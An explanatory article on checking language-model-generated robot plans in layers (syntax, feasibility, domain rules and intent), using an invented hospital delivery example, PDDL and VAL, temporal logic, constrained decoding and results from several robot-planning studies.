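# Checking AI-generated robot plans in layers: syntax, feasibility, domain rules and intent

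## What is checked, and why one check is not enough

A robot plan is a finite list of actions, sometimes with branches, for a robot to carry out. The program that produces the plan is called the planner. For decades, planners were search programs that used a hand-written model of the robot's world. Since 2022, many have been large language models, which take a request in ordinary language and write out the actions as text. That text may name an action the robot does not have, put the steps in an impossible order, break a rule of the building, or give a flawless plan for the wrong task. Before the robot moves, engineers can test for these faults separately with a syntax check, a feasibility check, a rule check and an intent check, respectively.

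### A hospital errand

Take an invented case. A hospital robot stands at its charging dock and receives the request "Take the blood sample from Ward 3 to the laboratory, then return to the dock." It has three actions: `go(place)`, `pick(item)` and `place(item, place)`. Ward 3 holds the blood sample and also a urine sample. The robot's map lets it drive from the dock to Ward 3, from Ward 3 into either the main corridor or the shorter isolation corridor, from either corridor to the laboratory, and from the laboratory back to the dock. The hospital has two standing rules:

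- Rule 1: never carry a sample through the isolation corridor.
- Rule 2: a sample that the robot picks up must end in the laboratory.

A good plan, Plan A, has six steps: `go(ward3)`, `pick(blood_sample)`, `go(main_corridor)`, `go(lab)`, `place(blood_sample, lab)`, `go(dock)`.

To judge such a list, a program needs a description of the world that the actions change. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which it makes true. The precondition of `pick(blood_sample)` is that the robot is where the sample is and has an empty gripper; the effect is that the robot holds the sample. Applying the effects one after another, from the starting state onward, gives the plan's trace, the sequence of states it passes through. Plan A has this one:

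| After | Robot | Blood sample |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | dock | Ward 3 |
| `go(ward3)` | Ward 3 | Ward 3 |
| `pick(blood_sample)` | Ward 3 | in the gripper |
| `go(main_corridor)` | main corridor | in the gripper |
| `go(lab)` | laboratory | in the gripper |
| `place(blood_sample, lab)` | laboratory | laboratory |
| `go(dock)` | dock | laboratory |

This way of describing actions goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a problem-solving program for a robot that moved around rooms and pushed boxes. Nilsson and Fikes listed only the facts that each action changes and assumed that everything else stays the same, so nobody has to write down that driving along a corridor leaves the urine sample in Ward 3. They also kept the description of an action separate from the routine that moves the robot. The distinction still matters because a trace is a prediction. In an example from *Physical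 AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), a gripper closes without securing the cup. The trace would still show the robot holding it.

### How a language model writes a plan

*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt it uses, which is fairly typical. The prompt tells the model to act as a planning expert and supplies two files in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard notation for planning problems. The domain file lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The prompt asks for plan steps only, one per line in a fixed format, with no comments and no objects from outside the problem file. It also asks the model to make sure that every precondition holds and that the plan violates no constraint.

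A language model produces a plan as a sequence of text, and as Fan and colleagues point out, this process does not inherently work through the states and compare them with the constraints. Before any extra training, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B got the format wrong in 90% of its plans for stacking blocks. In a domain about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, its format was nearly always right, but 98% of its plans failed because an action's precondition was not met.

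Larger models do far better. In the same work, GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, while the classical planner OPTIC, limited to five minutes per problem, solved 46% in one and 65% in the other. Fan and colleagues chose those problems to strain the classical planners. Language models also accept requests in plain English, which classical planners do not. But unlike classical planners, they do not build each step on a computed state, so a separate program has to supply that computation.

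### Four questions about a plan

Each of the following faulty versions of Plan A fails one check and gives no other cause for complaint.

| Plan | Actions | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| B | `go(ward3)`, `pick(blood_sample)`, `go(main_corridor)`, `go(lab)`, `deliver(blood_sample, lab)`, `go(dock)` | syntax |
| C | `pick(blood_sample)`, `go(ward3)`, `go(main_corridor)`, `go(lab)`, `place(blood_sample, lab)`, `go(dock)` | feasibility |
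| D | `go(ward3)`, `pick(blood_sample)`, `go(isolation_corridor)`, `go(lab)`, `place(blood_sample, lab)`, `go(dock)` | rules |
| E | `go(ward3)`, `pick(urine_sample)`, `go(main_corridor)`, `go(lab)`, `place(urine_sample, lab)`, `go(dock)` | intent |

The syntax check tests whether the plan is in the agreed format and uses only actions and arguments that exist. It needs only the text of the plan and a list of legal names. Plan B fails because the robot has no action called `deliver`. Although a person can see what Plan B means, a program cannot continue the trace past an action that has no listed effects, so the other checks can do little until someone repairs the name.

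The feasibility check tests whether the robot can carry out each action in the state left by the earlier ones. It needs the starting state and each action's preconditions and effects. Checking physical feasibility also requires geometry, such as a map and the robot's dimensions, and perhaps a simulator. Plan C fails at its first step because the robot is at the dock and the sample is in Ward 3. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which describes a program that validates plans automatically, gave the definition that most later work uses. A plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold when the robot reaches that action, and it is valid if it is executable and its last state satisfies the goal. Checking the last state therefore relies on someone having written down the right goal.

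A rule check, which some authors call policy compliance, tests the plan against domain rules, which are the requirements of a workplace, a standard or a law that hold whatever the task. It needs the trace and the rules in a form that a program can test. Plan D is feasible and gets the blood to the laboratory sooner than Plan A, but it carries a sample through the isolation corridor. The request does not mention corridors, and no precondition of `go` keeps the robot out of one, so a program that uses only the request and the preconditions would not catch this.

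The remaining plan, Plan E, is well formed and feasible. It keeps to the main corridor and leaves the sample it picked up in the laboratory, as Rule 2 requires, but the sample is the wrong one. The intent check tests whether the plan does what the person asked, no less and no more, so it needs the request itself. Intent covers more than the end result. *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, counts an instruction as followed only if the robot meets its conditions for both the final arrangement and how the robot gets there.

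Intent is also the hardest of the four to check, because a program cannot directly compare a list of actions with an English sentence. Something must first translate the sentence into a specification, a formal statement that the plan can pass or fail. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes whether the robot understood the request from whether the plan satisfies the resulting specification. If a language model misreads the errand and writes the goal as "urine sample in the laboratory", Plan E still satisfies that goal.

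### Passing one check says little about the next

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on roughly the question of whether a planner good enough to pass one check would mostly pass the rest. The paper's benchmark, DESPITE, consists of robot tasks with a danger in them. In one, the robot is asked to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but leaving it on the table triggers a danger condition, which the benchmark defines as a logical test on the state. The task description mentions the child but doesn't tell the model which actions count as dangerous. A validator then determines whether the plan reaches the goal and whether it triggers the danger condition on the way.

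On the 1,044 hardest tasks, the best planner, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to produce a workable plan 0.4% of the time and produced a dangerous one just over 28% of the time. Five models reached the goal in more than 90% of tasks. The share of working plans that were also safe ranged from 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, across all 23 models, the share of tasks done safely was almost exactly the share of plans that reach the goal multiplied by the share that avoid the danger, whether or not they would work. If this relationship holds, a workable plan is about as likely to be dangerous as any other plan from the same model. Filtering for feasibility would therefore remove plans that get stuck but barely change the proportion of dangerous plans among those that remain.

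Newer versions of the top models in that test have since been released, so the percentages are out of date. The benchmark also measures whether a model can work out an unstated danger, which is harder than following a stated rule. A hospital that put Rule 1 in the prompt would presumably see fewer plans like Plan D. But neither point is a reason to expect that every feasible plan will be safe.

A low rate of violations at one check can also simply mean that most plans failed another check first. Fan and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, in two stages and counted its errors at each. Violations of safety constraints rose from 2% before training to 10% after the first stage, then fell to 4%. The rate started low because 98% of the untrained model's plans failed on a precondition, and the validator stops at the first failure, so hardly any plan got far enough to break a safety constraint.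 The rise after the first stage therefore did not mean that the model had become less safe.

*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) tested the checks separately and together on drone programs written by a language model. One group of checks examines the program's syntax, its calls to the drone's software and its match with the requested mission. The other runs the program in a simulator and checks the flight path for problems such as collisions, wrong altitude and incomplete coverage. When a check fails, the language model receives a diagnosis and may rewrite the program, up to three times. Without any checks, 34% of runs succeeded, compared with 44% with only the program checks, 56% with only the flight-path checks and 88% with both. These figures come from 50 simulated runs over five kinds of mission. They reflect checking and rewriting together, so they don't show how many faults each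 check would catch by itself. By default, the same model, o3-mini, also both wrote the programs and judged whether they matched the request. Still, combining the two groups gives a large gain because each can detect faults that the other can't, such as a call to a nonexistent function in the program or a collision with a building on the flight path.

### Always, eventually, next

Rule 1 is a condition on the whole trip, so it cannot be tested by looking at the last state alone. The usual notation for such conditions is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Three of them do most of the work:

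- G, "always": `G not (carrying_sample and at_isolation_corridor)` means that the robot is never in the isolation corridor with a sample.
- F, "eventually": `F blood_in_lab` means that the blood sample is in the laboratory now or at some later point.
- X, "next": `X at_ward3` means that the robot is at Ward 3 in the very next state.

The notation is compact and easy to get wrong. For example, every plan satisfies `F at_dock`, a plausible translation of "return to the dock", because the robot starts at the dock.

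A subtler mistake is possible because the notation's standard meaning assumes runs that never end, whereas plans do end. De Giacomo and Vardi explain how this changes the meaning of formulas in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. On an endless run, `G F p` means that p keeps coming true, but on a finite trace it means only that p is true in the last state. `X p` is always false in the last state because there is no next one. Anyone who copies a formula from a textbook on endlessly running systems may therefore be testing a different condition from the one they intended.

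For a single list of actions, a program can check the one trace against a temporal-logic formula. A plan with branches, or a robot in a changing environment, has many possible traces. A model checker is a program that tests every possible trace of a model against the formula.

### What a pass is worth

Industries that run dangerous equipment often have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case has four parts: the claim to establish, the measurements or proofs that serve as evidence, the argument for why that evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions that must be true for the argument to work.

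Passing a check supports one specific claim about a robot plan and doesn't show that the plan is safe in general. Suppose Plan A passes the check for Rule 1. The claim is that the robot will not carry a sample through the isolation corridor. The evidence is the checker's result on the seven states of the trace. The argument is that the trace includes every place the robot visits, so any violation would appear in it. The assumptions are the weak point, because the map has to label the corridors correctly, the robot has to follow the planned route, and nobody can have left a sample on its tray before it set off. The evidence can also be faulty, since a check may pass a bad plan (a false acceptance) or block a good one (a false rejection).

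Several researchers state their results in something like this form. Astu and colleagues limit each acceptance to the mission and environment they tested and disclaim any formal guarantee. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives each layer of checking a contract, with an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output, so that one layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) build the condition into the logic, using formulas of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the robot behaves as specified". Such a formula is also true when the environment does not behave as assumed, whatever the robot does.

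*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, lists ways a plan can pass verification and still be unsafe, including stale perception, incomplete descriptions of the world and geometrically impossible movements. Each of these is a failed assumption, and a safety case at least requires someone to write the assumptions down.

### Where the checks come from

The oldest line of research behind these checks is classical planning, which runs from STRIPS through PDDL, a common standard since 1998, to VAL. Howey and colleagues built VAL to check the several thousand plans that competitors produced for the third International Planning Competition. Another line uses temporal logic, which Pnueli (1977) proposed in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* for proving programs correct. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recount that researchers had applied a related logic to the controller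 of a walking robot by 1995. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, used model checkers to generate robot plans that satisfy a temporal logic formula from the outset.

Robot planners began using language models in 2022. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces their development from SayCan, which picks one skill at a time based on how useful it sounds and how likely it is to succeed, to Code as Policies, in which the model writes a whole program for the robot. A whole program can go through every check before the robot moves, but when a planner chooses step by step, only the next step is available to check.

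### Other ways to divide the work

The division into syntax, feasibility, rules and intent is one of several in use. Fan and colleagues use a similar one, sorting failed plans into format errors, constraint violations, precondition violations and missed goals. Astu and colleagues split the syntax check in two but combine physical limits and rules, examining obstacles and no-fly regions in one stage. *Soteria* (2026), a system for language-model agents that call software tools, verifies that every call meets its preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible trace obeys the policies. None of these checks covers what the user meant. The three-layer architecture does cover intent, in a single layer with policy and ethics. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, instead divides the subject by stage of work into specifying,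 verifying and enforcing a property.

Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, distinguish between structure, task meaning, geometric feasibility and completion, and note that a valid plan format does not guarantee any of the other three. In their logs from a simulated fleet of twenty robots, an operator asked for a column, and the system accepted a well-formed plan that put the robots side by side. In another run, a replan dropped one of the originally requested robots from the list of robots to check, so the software reported that all robots had arrived while that one was still at its starting position. No check on a plan can establish in advance that the robots will complete the task.

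These boundaries affect how to read published numbers. *SafeInferCom* (2026) classifies plans as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. It counts both broken preconditions and broken safety constraints as unsafe, so Plan C and Plan D would get the same verdict. On its standard benchmarks, the label mostly reflects broken preconditions, so a low "unsafe" rate there mainly shows that a planner can put its steps in a workable order.

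## The syntax check: is the plan well formed?

The syntax check is usually the cheapest of the four, because it needs no map, starting state or simulator. Suppose the hospital robot's software expects plans in JSON, a common text notation for lists and named fields. The fifth step of Plan A might look like this:

`{"id": 5, "action": "place", "args": ["blood_sample", "lab"], "after": [4]}`

The `after` field lists the steps that must finish before this one starts. The check then has five stages:

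| Stage | Question | A fifth step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Can a program read the text as JSON? | the closing brace is missing |
| Schema | Does the step have the required fields, with the right types and nesting? | `"id": "five"` |
| Actions | Is the action on the permitted list, with the right number and types of arguments? | `deliver(blood_sample, lab)` or `place(blood_sample)` |
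| Objects | Does everything the step names exist? | `place(blood_sample, lab2)` |
| References | Does the step refer only to steps it may depend on? | `"after": [6]` |

A schema formally describes the fields a text must contain, the type of each field, and how the fields may nest. Nesting matters once a plan has branches or parallel parts. In the fleet-control system that Tuzov and colleagues built, a plan is a tree. Each leaf is one of four kinds of action, such as sending a set of robots to a set of goals or assembling a formation. Two kinds of container run their contents in sequence or in parallel. The plan is typed, meaning every part has a declared kind with its own required fields.

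Plan B passes the first two stages because a program can read it and every step has an action and a list of arguments. It fails at the third stage, where the program reports `deliver` in step 5 as an unknown action. The same stage would catch `place(lab, blood_sample)`, which uses a real action and two real names but treats the laboratory as an item. The fourth stage would reject `go(ward7)` in a hospital with six wards. Whether the blood sample is in Ward 3 depends on the state of the world, so the feasibility check tests that instead.

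References need their own stage because a step can be correct by itself and still make the plan unusable. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026), which is unrelated to the model checker of the same name, describes a planner for industrial maintenance. Each plan consists of four numbered lists: the tasks, the software agent that does each one, the earlier steps it depends on, and the expected output. The validator requires the four lists to be equally long, the numbering to run from 1 without gaps, every agent to be on a permitted list, and every dependency to point to a lower-numbered step. The last rule also prevents deadlock, because if steps were waiting for each other in a circle, at least one would have to depend on itself or a later step.

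Ozaki and Patel ran this validator on 141 plans from each of five models. The share that passed ranged from 2% for gpt-oss-120b to 98% for Mistral Medium, and the most common faults were lists of unequal length, unknown agents and broken numbering. One missing line fails the whole plan, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's ideas were wrong. But the software that has to carry out the plan can't use a malformed one, even if its ideas are sound.

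### Checking the text after the model has written it

The simplest approach is to let the model write the plan freely and then check it. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture*, did this for a robot that inspects orchards. GPT-4o wrote each mission in XML, another text notation, and a standard validator checked it against an XML schema that included the robot's permitted tasks. The system returned invalid missions to the model with the error message. Because the robot works without a network connection, it repeated the validation when it received the file, in case transmission had corrupted it.

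All eleven reported missions were syntactically valid. The five that needed no spatial reasoning also did what the user wanted. Of the six that did, five failed, including two attempts to visit the four corners of the orchard. The sixth was supposed to sample as many trees as possible within 100 metres and covered about 17. Newer models may well handle the geometry better, but the XML schema would still accept these wrong routes from any model.

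*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) checked behaviour trees, which are branching programs that choose a robot's next action based on whether the previous one succeeded. Its parser sorts failures into four groups: replies that are not XML, malformed XML, trees with missing parts, and trees that use an action or condition outside the permitted list. On 50 test commands, the 10-billion-parameter model Falcon3 produced no acceptable trees when given only instructions and the list of permitted actions. Training it on about 2,000 examples raised the success rate to 72%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised it to 94% without training and 98% with it. A model that keeps failing a syntax check may therefore just need worked examples in its prompt.

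### A smaller language

A model writing in a general programming language like Python can make many errors that have nothing to do with the task. VeBot, a system described in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a small robot language instead. A program in this language is mostly a list of commands such as `goto 0, 0, 90;` and `grasp "bottle";`, with conditions and loops where needed. Each command hides the details of controlling motors and reading sensors.

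A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can use, checks the text in three passes. The first splits it into words, numbers and symbols, and rejects malformed ones such as the number `123.23.45`. The second tests whether these form legal commands, and rejects `forward 10, 5;` because `forward` takes one number. The third checks meaning, catching undefined variables, arguments of the wrong type and values out of range. It also requires the program to start the robot's mapping system before using `goto`. This requirement is a precondition, so it overlaps with the feasibility check. After finding an error, the compiler skips the faulty fragment and continues, so one pass can report several errors.

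With up to five rounds of correction, VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 simulated household tasks with each of five language models, while three systems that generate Python stayed below 60%. On 15 tasks with a real robot, VeBot succeeded on 80% to 93% and the others on 20% to 53%. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the small language, because VeBot also gives clearer error messages and checks each section of the program for collisions before the robot runs it. Nie and colleagues also count a task as successful if the program runs without errors, so a program that fetched the wrong bottle would still count as a success.

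### Enforcing the format during generation

A system can also prevent format errors. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, a separate program works out which tokens the format allows at that point, sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the probabilities of the allowed ones. After `"action": "`, the hospital robot's format allows only `go`, `pick` or `place`, so the model cannot write `deliver`.

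Robot developers already use this technique. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a robot-arm controller that compiles its command format into a finite-state machine, a table of which symbols may follow which. The model may stop only when the command is complete. The format specifies only how to write a command, so other parts of the system have to ensure, for example, that a gripper value is within range.

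Plan B illustrates the drawback of constrained decoding. A model that would otherwise have written `deliver` must now write something else. It may write `place`, which is right, or `pick`, which is permitted but wrong. Constrained decoding therefore prevents the error message but may leave the underlying mistake in the plan.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 79% and 100% of their outputs matched the schema. With constraints, all of them did. The constraint also improved some content, as two models that had written prices as text now wrote the correct numbers. But on a task that called for a web search and then an email, the smallest model produced only the search, with or without the constraint. This passed because the schema required only one call.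 Another model made both calls under the constraint but filled the email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (*Meta-Ctrl*, 2026) found a more extreme case with household robot plans. Without constraints, Llama 3 8B wrote plans that ran to completion in 24% of tasks and achieved the goal in 21%. When the decoder enforced only syntax, 97% of plans ran to completion but 1.4% achieved the goal. They attribute this to the model drifting towards the shortest well-formed plan, which runs but accomplishes nothing. Adding constraints on preconditions and goals raised success to 90%, so constrained decoding itself was not the problem. A team that measured only whether its plans were valid and ran would have mistaken the syntax-only version for a large improvement.

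Constrained decoding also doesn't remove the need for a later check. The model can reach its output limit partway through a plan, and many format descriptions don't specify which objects currently exist or which steps may refer to which other steps.

### Does enforcement make the content worse?

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format lowers accuracy, and about whether the loss comes from asking for the format or enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute most of the loss to the request. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three models on school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON barely lowered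 accuracy, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 25.3 points. One of these three models, Qwen3-8B, was also among the six in *The Format Tax*, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing a format can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the format allows that answer and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. At each position in the answer, constrained decoding divides the probability of each allowed token by Z, the total probability that the model gives to all the allowed tokens there. If the correct answer had probability P before, it now has probability P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T), where T is the last position. No Z is greater than 1, so this is at least P. In their experiments with matched prompts and formats, constrained decoding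 consistently did as well as free generation or better.

In practice, the proof's conditions may not hold. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON but the decoder did not enforce the schema, every output matched the schema and 91.5% were correct. When the decoder enforced the schema, every output still matched it but only 48% were correct. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Since the outputs without enforcement were already valid, a constraint that allowed all of them would not have changed them. Either the enforced version ruled out some harmless layout, such as a different order of fields, or the two set-ups differed in some other way.

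The effect also varies widely between models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints raised one model's score from 0% to 75% but lowered that of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%, so even a large model can do worse under constraints. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely first and then format the answer. That seems a sensible default for robot plans, but a team still has to test its own model and server with enforcement on and off, and measure whether the plans are correct as well as valid.

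### Nine configurations and a robot fleet

Tuzov and colleagues made such a comparison for robot plans. Their benchmark has 44 commands in twelve categories, including navigation, formations, sequences of steps and requests that the system should refer back to a person. Each model configuration answered every command five times, giving 220 responses per configuration. A program then parsed each plan, checked its structure and tested some requirements specific to the command, such as which robots the plan named or how many steps it had.

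The test therefore checks somewhat more than syntax, but much less than the whole request. For one command with explicit coordinates, it checks the robots and the number of distinct goals, but not the coordinates. For another, it counts the steps and looks for an idle step, but doesn't check that the robots go where the operator asked.

The table gives the share of responses that passed. "With schema" means the request supplied the plan schema as the required response format.

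| Model | Run | Without schema | With schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | locally | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | locally | 71.4% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B | locally | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | locally | 87.3% | 19.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | locally | 78.6% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | hosted | 90.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | hosted | 89.5% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | hosted | 91.4% | 88.6% |
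| Qwen3.5-397B | hosted | 93.2% | 95.0% |

The five local configurations without a schema produced 1,100 responses, of which 259 failed. Most of the failed responses were readable JSON with faulty contents, and only 34 could not be parsed. Another 82 had faulty formation fields or faulty instructions for getting robots into position, 81 had a faulty plan structure and 34 failed a check on goals. The scoring program put 22 of the remaining 28 under other messages, five under the reason for referring a request to a person and one under robot identifiers. It assigns each failure to a single category in a fixed order, so these numbers don't include every fault.

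The most striking result came from the local Qwen3.5-9B, which failed all five attempts on 34 of the 44 commands with the schema, compared with two commands without it. This suggests a systematic cause rather than bad luck in sampling. The hosted version of the same model also did worse with the schema, but by much less, which points to the serving software as part of the explanation.

Tuzov and colleagues describe their results as comparisons of logged configurations, which differ in model, serving software and sometimes provider or output limit. They do not claim to have isolated the effect of the schema. The exact model versions and full server settings are no longer available. They also reran some commands after connection errors, which may have mixed providers within one result. No robot moved in this benchmark, so it can't show how often a passing plan would have completed its mission.

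Their separate simulations don't fill that gap. All 18 runs in the selected series met their task conditions, but two of them replaced earlier runs that had completed only four of five tasks. Those two were run after a software change that removes surplus robots from a pickup. Because of these replacements, the perfect score is not an estimate of the success rate. The evaluation also tracked only the robots' positions, so a "carry" task counted as done once the same robot had been in the pickup zone and later in the drop-off zone.

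### Well-formed plans that were still wrong

The simulation logs are more useful for showing what a format check misses. In three of the 13 runs that used a language model, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot was already handling. Each assignment was valid on its own because it named a real robot and a legal destination, but the plan should not have included both. All three runs still finished their tasks, so counting completed missions would not have revealed the error.

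In the column that became a line, only the numbers were wrong. A formation lists how far each follower should be from the leader, lengthwise and sideways. For the first request, the model placed three followers 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 metres behind the leader, with no sideways offset. When the operator asked for a column again, the model set all the lengthwise offsets to zero and spread the robots sideways. Both versions contain two lists of three numbers, as the format requires. The system assembled the second formation, but the route planner found no path for it. To catch the error earlier, a program would need a definition of "column" to compare with the numbers.

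The mistaken "All agents arrived" report has a similar cause. After replanning, the list was missing one robot but was still valid, and every robot on it had arrived. Only a comparison with the operator's original command shows that one is missing. Tuzov and colleagues recommend recording separately which robots the operator requested and which ones the system planned for, skipped and detected arriving.

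### What a pass supports

If Plan A passes the syntax check, the validator's result is evidence that a program can read every step, that each step uses an action the robot has with arguments of the right number and type, that every named object is on the list, and that all references between steps are legal. The result applies only to the exact text that was checked.

The claim depends on the permitted list matching the software installed on the robot, the object list being up to date, and the validator being correct. When Tuzov and colleagues applied their current validator to saved responses from Nemotron, two failures became passes because those responses had used an accepted way of asking for clarification.

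The robot must also execute the same plan that the validator checked. Some systems edit plans along the way. The fleet software, for example, converts certain values to the expected type, removes surplus assignments and shifts goals that are already occupied. If anything changes after the check, the program has to check the new version. The second validation on the orchard robot guards against accidental changes made after the first.

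Plans C, D and E would all pass this check, so a pass is no evidence that the robot can or should carry out a plan's steps. It does justify computing the plan's trace, which the remaining checks need.

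## The feasibility check on paper: can each step follow from the last?

Once a program can read every step of a plan, it can work out what each step would do. The feasibility check on paper starts from a description of the world and applies the plan to it, one action at a time. It ignores geometry, so it can't tell whether an arm will reach a shelf. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
state = starting state
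for each action in the plan:
    if any precondition is false in state:
        report the action and the precondition, then stop
    remove the facts that the action makes false
    add the facts that the action makes true
report whether the goal is true in state
```

In a plain sequence of actions, each action needs a few lookups, so a plan with twice as many steps takes about twice as long to check. Finding a plan can be much harder, because the number of sequences a search program has to consider may grow exponentially with the number of objects.

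Here is the procedure applied to the hospital robot's good plan, Plan A, and to Plan C, which puts the first two steps in the wrong order:

| Plan | Action | Preconditions | State before the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `go(ward3)` | a route to Ward 3 | robot at dock | pass |
| A | `pick(blood_sample)` | robot beside the sample, gripper empty | both in Ward 3, gripper empty | pass |
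| A | `go(main_corridor)` | a route to the main corridor | robot in Ward 3 | pass |
| A | `go(lab)` | a route to the laboratory | robot in main corridor | pass |
| A | `place(blood_sample, lab)` | robot in the laboratory, holding the sample | both true | pass |
| A | `go(dock)` | a route to the dock | robot in laboratory | pass |
| A | (end) | goal: sample in laboratory, robot at dock | both true | valid |
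| C | `pick(blood_sample)` | robot beside the sample, gripper empty | robot at dock, sample in Ward 3 | fail |

The check of Plan C stops at the first step. If the program skipped that step and continued, it would also report a failure at `place`, because the gripper would be empty. Swapping the first two steps fixes both failures, so the second report would be redundant.

### PDDL and VAL

The procedure needs the preconditions and effects in a form that a program can read. In PDDL, an engineer could describe `pick` like this:

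```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (item-at ?i ?p) (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?i)
               (not (item-at ?i ?p))
               (not (gripper-empty))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for a particular item and place. This version lists the place as well as the item so the precondition can require the robot and the item to be in the same place.

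Even with a shared notation, researchers could disagree about what a plan meant. They largely agreed about plain sequences, but actions that overlap in time could be read in several ways. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, explain that the third International Planning Competition began by fixing one definition of a plan's meaning, which made it possible to write the validator VAL. VAL also made the definition easier to learn because, as Howey and colleagues point out, few people read a formal definition in detail, but anyone can run a plan through VAL and see whether it behaves as they expected.

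When a plan fails, VAL can also report what would have to change. If a precondition has several parts, VAL lists only the unsatisfied ones and indicates whether all of them must be made true or just one. For Plan C, it would report that `(robot-at ward3)` must be true before the first step. It generally leaves the choice of action to a person or another program, because an added action may interfere with later steps.

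### Battery, load and time

A battery level needs a number, not a true-or-false fact. PDDL2.1, the 2003 version of the language, lets actions test and change numbers. Suppose that each `go` action requires at least 2 units of charge and uses 2. If the robot leaves the dock with 7 units, it reaches Ward 3 with 5, the main corridor with 3 and the laboratory with 1, so `go(dock)` fails. For a load limit, `pick` similarly requires the count of carried items to be below the limit, then adds one to the count. The check still needs only one pass through the plan.

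Actions that take time are more complicated to check, because they may have conditions at the start, at the end and throughout. VAL splits each of these actions into a start event and an end event, and places them on a timeline with the events of all other actions. If the world changes only at these events, VAL can check a condition that must hold throughout an action by testing it after each event in between.

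The charge of a battery that drains and charges at the same time also changes between events. Howey and colleagues use the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0, for times t between 0 and 3, as an example. The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so a test at both ends would pass, but at t = 1 it is −1 and the condition fails. VAL therefore has to check whether the curve crosses zero anywhere in the interval.

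That is only practical for some curves. Howey and colleagues prove that every changing quantity follows a polynomial if two conditions hold. First, the formulas for the rates of change use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and never divide by a changing quantity. Second, no quantity's rate depends on that quantity, even indirectly. A battery that charges more slowly as it fills breaks the second condition. For their work on operations planning for the Mars lander Beagle 2, they extended VAL to handle some exponential curves. In one example, VAL detected that the battery's charge would fall below its minimum early on, when the lander's activities used more power than its solar panels supplied.

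*Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) extended the language further with PDDL+. It defined the meaning of PDDL+ by translating planning problems into hybrid automata, models that switch between modes and change continuously within each one.

### Plans with branches

When a plan has branches, the program has to follow every path, and the plan passes only if all of them pass. At each test in the plan, the program makes a copy of the state for each branch, adds the result that branch assumes, and continues checking from each copy separately.

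Suppose someone adds a test to Plan A so that the robot, when in the main corridor, checks whether the laboratory is open and drives to the dock if it isn't. The branch for an open laboratory passes, but the branch for a closed one fails because the map has no route from the main corridor to the dock. The check on paper finds this fault immediately, while trial runs could easily miss it because the laboratory may be open every day for months.

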